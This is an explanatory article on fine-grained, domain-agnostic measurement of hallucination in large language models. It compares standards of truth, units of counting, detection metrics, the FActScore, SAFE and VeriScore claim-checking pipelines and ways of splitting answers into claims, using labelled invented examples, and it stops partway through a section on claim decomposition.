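# Domain-Agnostic, Fine-Grained Measurement of Hallucination in Large Language Models

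## What does it mean to measure hallucination piece by piece?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, one word or word fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that a chosen standard does not support. Much of the confusion in the field comes from not stating that standard.

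The word "hallucination" is older than chatbots. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support. Once models began answering questions without a source document, it also came to mean false statements about the world. Some computer scientists dislike the term because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it remains in common use.

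Early work mostly gave a whole answer one verdict, hallucinated or not, whereas fine-grained methods judge its parts. A single verdict suits long answers badly, because rejecting every output that contains an error discards a lot of sound text. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) collected 6,461 model outputs in which human annotators had marked the unsupported words. The average output is 97 words long, and annotators marked between ten and eleven of them. In answers to questions about a supplied passage, they marked about 7 words in 131.

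### Three standards for one sentence

Factuality means that a statement agrees with the world. In practice, researchers check this against an outside source they consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. Groundedness, also called faithfulness, means that a statement is supported by a particular text, such as a document the user supplied or a source the model cited. Some researchers also check statements against the text the model was trained on.

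Suppose a chatbot says, "The Ferris Museum is free on Sundays," but the museum began charging on Sundays this spring. The user has supplied a visitor leaflet that lists opening hours but no prices. The web pages in the model's training data all date from last year, when Sunday entry was free. The sentence is false when judged against the world. It is unsupported when judged against the leaflet, though not contradicted. It is correct when judged against the training data, because the model accurately reproduced what it learned.

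*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives similar cases. In one, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo. That answer is out of date after the 2024 Paris Games, but it matches what the model had learned. In another, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but not grounded in the document. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful to the article but false. Correcting the title would make the summary true, but it would no longer be faithful to the article.

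Bang and colleagues propose using "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the input or the training data, and treating factuality as a separate problem. Their best argument is that the two problems have different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no information, whereas looking things up supplies information that its training did not.

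Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, object that a model may have learned something from another source, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article need not be a conflict with the training data. Where large training collections are public, researchers can search them directly, as Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did in *HALoGEN* for errors that models had made. The names of non-existent software packages often appeared verbatim in the collections. When models made false statements about where US senators had studied, the collections often contained the correct information. The training standard can therefore separate errors that look alike to a user, but for most current models nobody outside the developer can apply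 it.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues require anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference world, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in the answer to an input *x* then gets a value *T*(*x*, *c*), which is true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, and unknown claims do not count. Ravichander and colleagues count any claim that a supplied text does not entail, even if the claim is correct. When checked against the leaflet, the museum sentence is therefore a hallucination only under Ravichander and colleagues' rule.

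The common labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are little help here because papers define "extrinsic" differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) says that intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source document and extrinsic ones add material that can't be verified from it. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it to mean inconsistent with training data or reality, so the Tokyo answer counts as both intrinsic and extrinsic. Readers therefore need to know which definition an "extrinsic hallucination rate" uses before they can interpret it.

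Automatic checkers, too, can partly test factuality when instructed to test groundedness. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) tested whether four large models could locate material in an output that a source text did not support. The models had particular difficulty with statements that were true but absent from the source, because these agreed with what the models had already learned.

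### From the whole answer down to the word

Once the standard is settled, someone has to choose the unit. Consider this invented two-sentence answer:

"Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and studied physics in Paris. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911."

The 1911 prize was for chemistry, and everything else is right.

| Unit | Wrong pieces | Share wrong | What a reader learns |
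|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 of 1 | 100% | There is an error somewhere |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% | The error is in the sentence about prizes |
| Claim | 1 of 4 | 25% | The statement about the 1911 prize is false and the other three hold |
| Span | 1 marked stretch | – | The text to correct is "Medicine" |
| Word | 1 of 28 | 3.6% | Very little of the text needs changing |

A claim is a short statement that someone can judge true or false by itself, and it need not appear in the answer word for word. Here the false claim would be "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911", with the name in place of "She". A span is a stretch of the answer's own words. "Medicine" is an error only in combination with Curie and 1911, so the claim better explains what went wrong. The span better shows an editor where to make the correction, but annotators can reasonably choose different spans. One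 might mark only "Medicine", and another all of "the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911", which raises the number of wrong words from one to seven. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* describes each error in free text instead, on the grounds that existing formats could not express every kind of error.

A single mistake has produced hallucination rates from 3.6% to 100%, depending on the unit counted, so a rate means very little without its unit. Detection scores also vary with the unit. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored one set of detector predictions against annotations by character, word, named entity and sentence, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00. They also point out that fine verdicts can be combined into coarse ones but not recovered from them, because a verdict that an answer contains a false claim doesn't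 identify the claim.

Huang and Lane count a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it. They scored the same detectors at the word and sentence levels with F1, a measure of detection between 0 and 1, and the choice of level changed which detector came first. At the word level, a detector trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinated spans, led with 0.518. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 OpenAI model working from a written prompt, scored 0.498. At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini led with 0.691, and the trained detector scored 0.638.

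Coarse verdicts are not necessarily easier to get right, either. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on scientific peer reviews, models judging a whole review did no better than guessing, with a correlation of at most 0.03 between their verdicts and the correct labels. One detector did slightly better when judging sentence by sentence, but still not well.

### What stays fixed when the subject changes

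A method can be more or less domain-agnostic, depending on which of its parts stay the same when the subject changes, say from biographies to medical advice. The four parts that matter are the units, the instructions for extracting and judging them, the evidence source they are checked against, and the verifier, meaning the model, program or person that decides whether the evidence supports a unit. A method is fully domain-agnostic if all four stay fixed. Web search can count as a fixed evidence source, since the procedure is the same even though the pages it finds are different.

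By this test, most methods are general only in some parts. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues follow the same steps in nine areas, splitting the output into units, checking each one and counting the results, but the units and the way they are checked vary by area. For Python code, the unit is an imported package, which the verifier looks up in the Python Package Index. For scientific references, the unit is a title, which is checked against Semantic Scholar, a search index of papers. For summaries, GPT-3.5 extracts claims and compares them with the original text. For biographies, the researchers use FActScore, a method that checks claims one by one against Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues keep more of their method fixed. They check law, research and medicine claim by claim with the same web-search procedure, but judge programming responses as a whole.

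The parts of a method may need to change when it is applied to texts very different from those it was developed on. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) note that earlier claim-based methods had been tried almost exclusively on biographies, with sentences such as "Michael Collins was a pilot". Medical answers contain conditions ("If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor") and commands, which the old instructions handle badly. Huang and colleagues kept the claim as the unit, but wrote new instructions with medical examples and used a medical corpus as evidence. They removed Wikipedia from that corpus after searches for medical evidence occasionally returned the plots of films and television shows. The final score shifted substantially with the extraction method, the corpus and the verifier model, so a user cannot simply leave any of these at its default.

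"Domain" has more than one meaning. HALoGEN's nine areas include summarisation and text simplification, which are tasks that could concern any subject. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over questions and their truthful answers. A detector learns from one such distribution and is then tested on others. Under that definition, a new style of question can be a new domain even if the subject is the same.

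A fixed procedure can also perform unevenly. Huang and Lane ran the RAGTruth detector unchanged on all their tasks. It reached an F1 of 0.865 on questions about a supplied passage, where the test material came from the same collection as its training data, and 0.367 on open questions. GPT-5-mini with a prompt varied less, from 0.402 to 0.603, but its best score was well below the trained detector's best. "Domain-agnostic" describes how a method works, so the method's performance in each field has to be measured separately.

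### A model's rate and the errors in one answer

A developer comparing models wants these methods to measure the share of each model's statements that are unsupported, while a doctor or an editor reading a single answer wants to know which of its statements to distrust.

Even the rate can be calculated in different ways. Ravichander and colleagues calculate the share of unsupported units in each answer and then average over answers, leaving out prompts the model declined. Fan and colleagues write theirs as the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted and verifiable claims. Suppose one answer has 2 claims and another has 18, with one false claim in each. Averaging by answer gives a rate of 28%, while pooling the claims gives 10%.

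A verifier can measure a model's hallucination rate accurately yet be too unreliable to use for correcting its answers. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims, ten of them false. The verifier flags ten claims, but only five of those are false. The measured rate is 10%, which is correct, because the five missed errors and five false alarms cancel out. An editor who deleted every flagged claim would remove five true statements and leave five false ones.

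Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 5 of 10, or 0.5. Recall is the share of false claims that the verifier flagged, also 5 of 10. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is also 0.5 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A verifier that flags 40 claims and catches all ten errors has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, while an ordinary average would be 0.63. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, the best of the four models had an F1 of 0.67. If its precision and recall were about equal, about a third of its flags were false alarms and it missed about a third of the errors.

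Plain accuracy would make such systems look better than they are. Annotators marked about 11% of the words in the SHAM-Bench outputs, so a detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of about 89% and a recall of zero.

"Precision" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence source supports (3 of 4 in the Curie example). It measures the performance of the model that wrote the answer, while detection precision measures the performance of the verifier. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) need both senses in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*

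Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The verifier that flagged ten claims and a human who correctly marked the ten false claims would agree on 90 of the 100. Two judges who each flagged ten claims at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

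Papers still commonly report raw agreement. Two postgraduate students who checked over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues agreed 93.5% of the time on whether the cited reference was correct. That would give a kappa of 0.87 if each had found about half the references faulty, but about zero if each had found only a few faulty ones and never the same ones.

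## How does claim-by-claim scoring work?

Claim-by-claim scoring divides an answer into short claims, looks for evidence on each one and decides whether the evidence supports it. People can do all of this, but language models now do most of it. The basic score is factual precision, the share of supported claims. The present form of the procedure comes from FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). FActScore was designed around biographies, and most later changes deal with text that biographies seldom contain.

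An invented example shows where the methods differ. A user asks for a short biography of Lena Orvand, a made-up architect, and a chatbot answers:

"Lena Orvand is a Norwegian architect. She was born in Bergen in 1961 and trained under Marta Dahl. She founded Atelier Skarv, which designed the ferry terminal in Tromsø, the most beautiful building in northern Norway."

Suppose Wikipedia has an article on Orvand that gives 1963 as the year of birth, confirms the other facts and contains no opinion of the terminal.

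| | Claim | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena Orvand is Norwegian | Yes |
| 2 | Lena Orvand is an architect | Yes |
| 3 | Orvand was born in Bergen | Yes |
| 4 | Orvand was born in 1961 | No, it gives 1963 |
| 5 | Orvand trained under Marta Dahl | Yes |
| 6 | She founded Atelier Skarv | Yes, if "she" is Orvand |
| 7 | Atelier Skarv designed the ferry terminal in Tromsø | Yes |
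| 8 | The ferry terminal in Tromsø is the most beautiful building in northern Norway | No, this is an opinion |

Six of the eight claims have support, so factual precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Claim 6 is hard to check on its own because "she" could be Orvand or Dahl. Claim 8 is a matter of taste, so no source can show whether it is true or false.

### The share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces. Earlier researchers had either added a "partly supported" label, which annotators can interpret differently, or rejected any sentence with an error. Under the latter rule, one wrong digit would be enough to reject the second sentence of the Orvand answer. Min and colleagues instead judged each piece separately. They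 call each piece an atomic fact, even if it is false.

Let *M* be the model under test, *x* a prompt and *y* the model's answer. *A*(*y*) is the list of claims in the answer, |*A*(*y*)| is their number, and *C* is the evidence source. For each claim *a*, let *s*(*a*) be 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The score of one answer is

*f*(*y*) = Σ *s*(*a*) ÷ |*A*(*y*)|

where the sum runs over every claim in *A*(*y*). The score of the model is the average over prompts:

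FActScore(*M*) = E( *f*(*y*) | *M* responds to *x* )

The condition after the bar leaves out prompts that the model declined to answer.

The formula makes sense only under three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state openly:

- Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate. Claim 8 breaks this one.
- All claims matter equally. A wrong birth year costs Orvand's biographer exactly as much as a wrong profession would.
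- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia sometimes fails here: its article on Tim Fischer, a former Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gave 2009 as the start of the posting in the text and 2008 in a table.

These assumptions explain why Min and colleagues tested the method mainly on biographies. Biographies contain mostly specific facts and few opinions, and researchers can choose subjects of any nationality, profession or degree of fame. Wikipedia also covers people reasonably well and is mostly consistent. Min and colleagues warn against using the method where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict. Their only other test used ChatGPT's answers to ten requests for summaries of language-technology papers.

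Their automatic version replaces the human annotators with models. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, who rebuilt it with open models, describe how the original program works:

1. It cuts the answer into sentences.
2. It gives each sentence to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, with a few worked examples of similar sentences, and gets back a list of claims.
3. For each claim, it searches a copy of Wikipedia and keeps the five most relevant passages. Min and colleagues restricted the search to the article about the person in question.
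4. It places those passages before the claim, adds "True or False?" and sends the whole text to a verifier model.
5. It divides the number of "True" verdicts by the number of claims.

One configuration adds another check because a verifier can rely on its own guesses even when given passages. A separate model hides each word fragment of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely the hidden fragment is. The claim counts as supported only if the average likelihood passes a threshold and the verifier also accepts the claim. The verifier answered "True" for the false claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", an error Min and colleagues attributed to the name. The additional check rejected the claim based on a passage describing Oboh as a Canadian architect.

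The extraction model receives the sentence "She founded Atelier Skarv" from the Orvand answer without the surrounding sentences, so the claim keeps its pronoun. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a real example from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, where FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." An unresolved pronoun does little harm as long as the program compares every claim with the article on the right person. But the verifier will take "she" to be Orvand, so if the chatbot had meant Dahl, the program would check the claim against the wrong person's article.

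The opinion gets a true-or-false verdict like every other claim. Since the article doesn't mention the terminal's beauty, the verdict is presumably "False", and precision stays at 0.75. If the article quoted an admiring critic, the verdict could easily be "True". According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the released program also lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims by default, so this answer would score below 0.75.

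### Scoring biographies by hand

Before relying on models, Min and colleagues had human annotators apply the definition. They picked 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, across five levels of fame and four groups of nationalities. They sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system that combines a language model with web search.

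One group of annotators corrected claim lists that InstructGPT had drafted. They split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Another group, all freelance fact-checkers, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography. Where two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

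| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 40.8 |

The scores are outdated, since they describe systems from 2022 and early 2023, but the table still shows how the formula works. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts. Dividing its 50.0% of supported claims by that figure gives the score of 58.3%, so declining a prompt doesn't lower a model's score. The same calculation shows that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do.

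Some claims were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier mistake. One biography listed a television programme among the appearances of the singer Ylona Garcia. Annotators found no support for the appearance, so the claim that the programme was a TV show was irrelevant too. In other cases the whole sentence was about something else, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's answers contained such unrelated sentences, compared with roughly 1% for the other two systems, because PerplexityAI often copied search results whether or not they fitted the request.

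Scores fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's went from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half between the same two groups, even though it could look people up. All three systems were less accurate later in their answers. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with details such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. They did not test either explanation. A test that accepts only short answers will miss many of these later errors.

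The study also tested the first assumption and found that even biographies did not fully satisfy it. Min and colleagues looked at the labels on which two annotators disagreed and attributed about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but the metal detector he patented already existed. Opinions caused about a fifth of the disagreements. Five of a sample of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI were also subjective, often because the system had copied a journalist's praise from Wikipedia and presented it as fact.

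### From one article to the whole web

FActScore requires the user to specify in advance which article to check claims against. That works for a biography but not for a question such as how castles were decorated. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) removed this restriction with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches Google for evidence.

The pronoun became a problem when the source changed, because a web search for "She founded Atelier Skarv" doesn't start from an article on Orvand. SAFE therefore adds a rewriting step, which researchers call decontextualisation. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE uses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, then prompts a model once for every claim to replace vague references with names. Claim 6 becomes "Lena Orvand founded Atelier Skarv". If the model chose Dahl instead, the searches would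 probably find no support, and the answer's precision would fall from 0.75 to 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63, because of an error in the rewriting rather than in the chatbot's answer.

Next, a model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Wei and colleagues justify this step with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues never saw a model add an unrelated claim like this in their experiments. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one case, a user asked whether any castles were especially beautiful, the answer pointed to Castello Maniace in Sicily, and the check discarded the dates of the castle's construction. The remaining 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, so removing them was useful. These percentages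 come from only five texts and may differ elsewhere.

The remaining claims go through a search loop, which Fan and colleagues set out:

1. A model writes a search query, using the claim and any results already found.
2. Google returns short extracts from web pages, known as snippets, and SAFE adds them to the evidence.
3. The model writes another query in the light of the new results, until it has completed five rounds.
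4. The model reasons over all the snippets and decides whether they support the claim.

For claim 4, the first query might be "Lena Orvand architect born 1961". If a snippet gave 1963, the next query could look for a second source on the date. Later queries can in principle follow up on earlier results, but *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE's five queries often return the same information. SAFE also never opens the pages, so it can reject a true claim if the snippets don't include the evidence for it.

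Unlike FActScore, SAFE leaves irrelevant claims out of its factual precision. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) defines SAFE's score as the proportion of supported claims among those judged supported or unsupported. Under this rule, the human labels in the table above would give PerplexityAI about 85% instead of 71.5%, and InstructGPT about 49% instead of 42.5%.

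SAFE has no separate step for opinions. The remark about the ferry terminal is relevant to a biography of its architect, so it would probably pass the relevance check and go through five searches. The most likely verdict is "not supported", which leaves precision at 0.75. But precision could change without any change in the chatbot's accuracy. It would rise to 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88, if the verifier accepted the claim because a travel site called the terminal the most beautiful building in the north. It would fall to 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71, if the relevance check wrongly removed claim 7 and kept the opinion.

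### Leaving out what nobody can check

Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as verifiable, although ordinary answers also contain comparisons, advice, stories and opinions. In their examples, SAFE extracted the claim that the plant pigment betacyanin is "like a superhero cape" from one answer and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from another text. When no web page supports such statements, they lower the answer's score even if it contains no factual error.

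VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity needed to identify something in the real world. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. They prompt the extraction model to ignore personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. They acknowledge that this is a working definition and that some sentences are hard to classify.

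A test of whether the prompt separated facts from other material counted the verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to several types of request. Continuations of non-fiction books had 2.31, biographies 2.08, and general chatbot conversations 0.92. Short stories had only 0.03, even though they were the longest texts. These differences show that the extraction model responds to the type of writing.

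Under this restriction, VeriScore's prompt leaves out advice such as when to call a doctor, which may be the part of a medical answer that matters most to the patient. Dangerous advice would therefore not lower the score unless the answer also stated a false fact.

VeriScore handles pronouns during extraction with a sliding window. The program marks one sentence at a time and shows the model up to three sentences before it and up to one after. If the text answers a question, the program puts the question first. Otherwise, in paragraphs of more than five sentences, it adds the paragraph's opening sentence. The model may take claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to work out what that sentence refers to.

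When the program reaches "She founded Atelier Skarv", it also gives the model the request for a biography of Orvand, the two sentences before and the one after. The model can therefore write "Lena Orvand founded Atelier Skarv" without the extra call that SAFE makes for every claim. It could still name the wrong woman, but it has the information it needs to choose correctly. If a marked sentence contains nothing checkable, the model writes "No verifiable claim."

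VeriScore's search is simpler than SAFE's. The claim itself serves as the query, and the program searches once and keeps up to ten results. The verifier gets the title, snippet and link of each result, and its prompt tells it to consider whether the link leads to a trustworthy source. It then applies these rules to the parts of the claim:

- **Supported:** results support every part, and no result contradicts any part.
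- **Contradicted:** results contradict at least one part, and none supports that part.
- **Inconclusive:** for at least one part, the results either neither support nor contradict it, or do both.

The rules matter because VeriScore's claims can be longer than FActScore's. VeriScore's extraction model might well keep "Lena Orvand was born in Bergen in 1961" as one event. The birthplace is right, but the whole claim fails because the year is contradicted.

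When scoring claims, VeriScore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". Song and colleagues merged the two labels after people judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. About 94% of the 144 unsupported claims were therefore inconclusive. An unsupported claim in VeriScore is a hallucination only relative to the search results, and it may well be true.

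With the same division into claims, VeriScore drops the opinion about the terminal and keeps seven claims. Six are supported, so factual precision rises from 0.75 to 0.86. If the extraction model joined the place and year of birth into one claim, precision would be 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. VeriScore then computes a score called F1@K, which rewards an answer both for precision and for containing enough supported claims.

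Removing opinions does not remove irrelevant facts. If the chatbot had added "Oslo is the capital of Norway", VeriScore would have counted one more supported claim, even though the sentence is irrelevant to a reader asking about Orvand. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) criticises all three methods for crediting such claims. The criticism applies less to SAFE, which tries to filter out irrelevant claims, than to VeriScore and the automatic FActScore, which have no relevance label. In the paper's experiments scored with VeriScore, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that answered at length.

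### Cost, and the models behind a score

Checking a long answer this way takes many model calls. Song and colleagues report that processing 100 claims through SAFE's pipeline with GPT-4, one after another, took 35 minutes. With their own prompts, evaluating 400 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, cost $1,038. They therefore trained two small open models on GPT-4 and GPT-4o output, one to extract claims and one to judge them. Extracting claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on a single graphics processor, because the program had to move the window along sentence by sentence.

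Later versions save time by merging or skipping steps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and judges claims together, using evidence gathered beforehand, and ran about 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. FaStFact starts with a model's own verdicts and searches for evidence only when the model's confidence in a verdict is below 0.995. This reduces the number of searches but relies on the model being right when it is confident. Fan and colleagues' checker keeps SAFE's loop but lets a model stop as soon as it judges the evidence sufficient.

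Researchers still use the older methods, now with newer models. Fan and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most work continued to use SAFE. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ran FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore with GPT-5.4 and added each summary's source document to the web evidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore with GPT-5. Studies that use the same method therefore follow the same steps but may use different models. The original FActScore program gave GPT-4's biographies a score of 73.1% with ChatGPT as verifier and 59.9% with its other configuration. Lage and Ostermann's version, which used open models for both extraction and judging, gave them 50.1%.

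## How should an answer be divided into claims?

One sentence of the invented Orvand biography reads "She was born in Bergen in 1961 and trained under Marta Dahl." Only the year is wrong, but the sentence's factual precision depends on how a program divides it:

| Claims about Orvand | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| born in Bergen in 1961; trained under Dahl | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| born in Bergen; born in 1961; trained under Dahl | 2 of 3 | 67% |
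| was born; born in Bergen; born in 1961; trained under Dahl | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| born in Bergen; born in 1961; born in Bergen in 1961; trained under Dahl | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Every claim in the table follows from the sentence, and every verdict is right. The precision changes only because the division does.

### What a good list of claims needs

Researchers largely agree on four requirements:

- Each claim follows from the text, so if the text is true, the claim is true.
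- Together, the claims cover everything in the text that a source could confirm or refute, and nothing else.
- Each claim makes sense by itself.
- No claim repeats another.

*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how poorly extracted claims can distort an answer's score. If a chatbot calls Sydney the capital of Australia, but the extraction model writes "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, Australia", the verifier accepts the claim and the chatbot gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Repetition can also make an answer with one error look mostly wrong, if that error appears in three claims.

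Many researchers also want claims to be atomic, but struggle to define the term. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, call a claim atomic if splitting it further would lose meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, leave atomicity out of their criteria because it is unclear when to stop splitting. For example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "California exists".

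There is also no single correct list of claims to compare a program's output with. Zhang and colleagues had annotators divide 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims. The best model they prompted with three examples scored an F1 of 0.21 against the human lists when counting identical wording and 0.44 when counting similar wording. A small model trained on 350 of the answers scored 0.41 and 0.66. A low score doesn't prove that a list is bad, since two careful people could also write different lists.

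The requirements conflict with one another. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer about Andrew Johnson, the US president impeached in 1868. It states that his impeachment set a precedent that impeachment is for clear cases of serious misconduct and not for political disagreements. A program could split this into "Andrew Johnson was impeached", "The impeachment set a precedent" and "Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct". The first claim is true but leaves out the precedent, the second doesn't identify it, and the third is an opinion about how impeachment ought to work. None of the three contains the original sentence's historical claim about how Johnson's impeachment affected later events.

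Keeping the sentence whole preserves that claim but makes it harder to check. Song and colleagues found that searches for long, complex assertions often miss the relevant pages.

Making claims stand alone can cause repetition. If every claim about Orvand begins "Lena Orvand, the Norwegian architect born in Bergen", a mistake about the birthplace would make all of them false.

### The same biographies, divided in six ways

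*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the way a text is divided into claims can, by itself, change its score. The study used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models, which Min and colleagues had published. It divided these texts into claims in six ways and scored every version with the same verifier, using Wikipedia as the source.

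Five of the six divisions came from prompting a language model. For the sixth, a parser (a program that analyses grammar) picked out each verb or description and the words that belong to it. A language model then turned these fragments into sentences.

| Division | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the source sentence | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
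| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are useful only for comparing ways of dividing an answer. The parser lowered the average score by at least about nine points. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights, and Wikipedia is unlikely to state that anywhere. The parser also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 came first with all five prompts but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and a version of the open model Alpaca.

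Scores differed much less between prompts, by 2.3 points on average, although for GPT-4's biographies alone they ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%. The number of claims doesn't explain these differences, because the coarsest and finest divisions had the same average score. FActScore's penalty for lists with fewer than ten claims may have lowered the coarsest division's score, since that division produced only about 11 claims for the average Alpaca biography.

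The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. Two prompts with the same examples but different instructions produced nearly the same number of claims and nearly the same score. For their own prompt, Wanner and colleagues rewrote the examples by hand so that each claim stated one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an idea they took from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Their prompt produced about a third more claims than FActScore's.

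They argue that the most reliable FActScore comes from the best division. They measure the quality of a division with DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that follow from the source sentences. Their prompt scored 42.3, FActScore's 31.7 and WiCE's 20.0. But Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that a model could get a high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly. DecompScore also cannot show that finer division is better, because it rewards finer division by design.

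Wanner and colleagues also recommend deleting every claim that does not follow from its source sentence before checking the rest. This keeps claims added by the extraction model from counting against the chatbot, and it doesn't depend on DecompScore. With FActScore's prompt, the average score rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. Some of that rise may come from refusals to answer, which were among the texts and leave few claims after the deletion.

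### Including too much and leaving too much out

Song and colleagues compared their extraction method, VeriScore, with SAFE's by asking three people to judge the claim lists each produced. They took 15 texts from each of eight collections, including biographies, short stories, Wikipedia articles and answers on history. GPT-4 extracted the claims from half the texts and Claude 3 from the other half. For each text, the raters chose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content.

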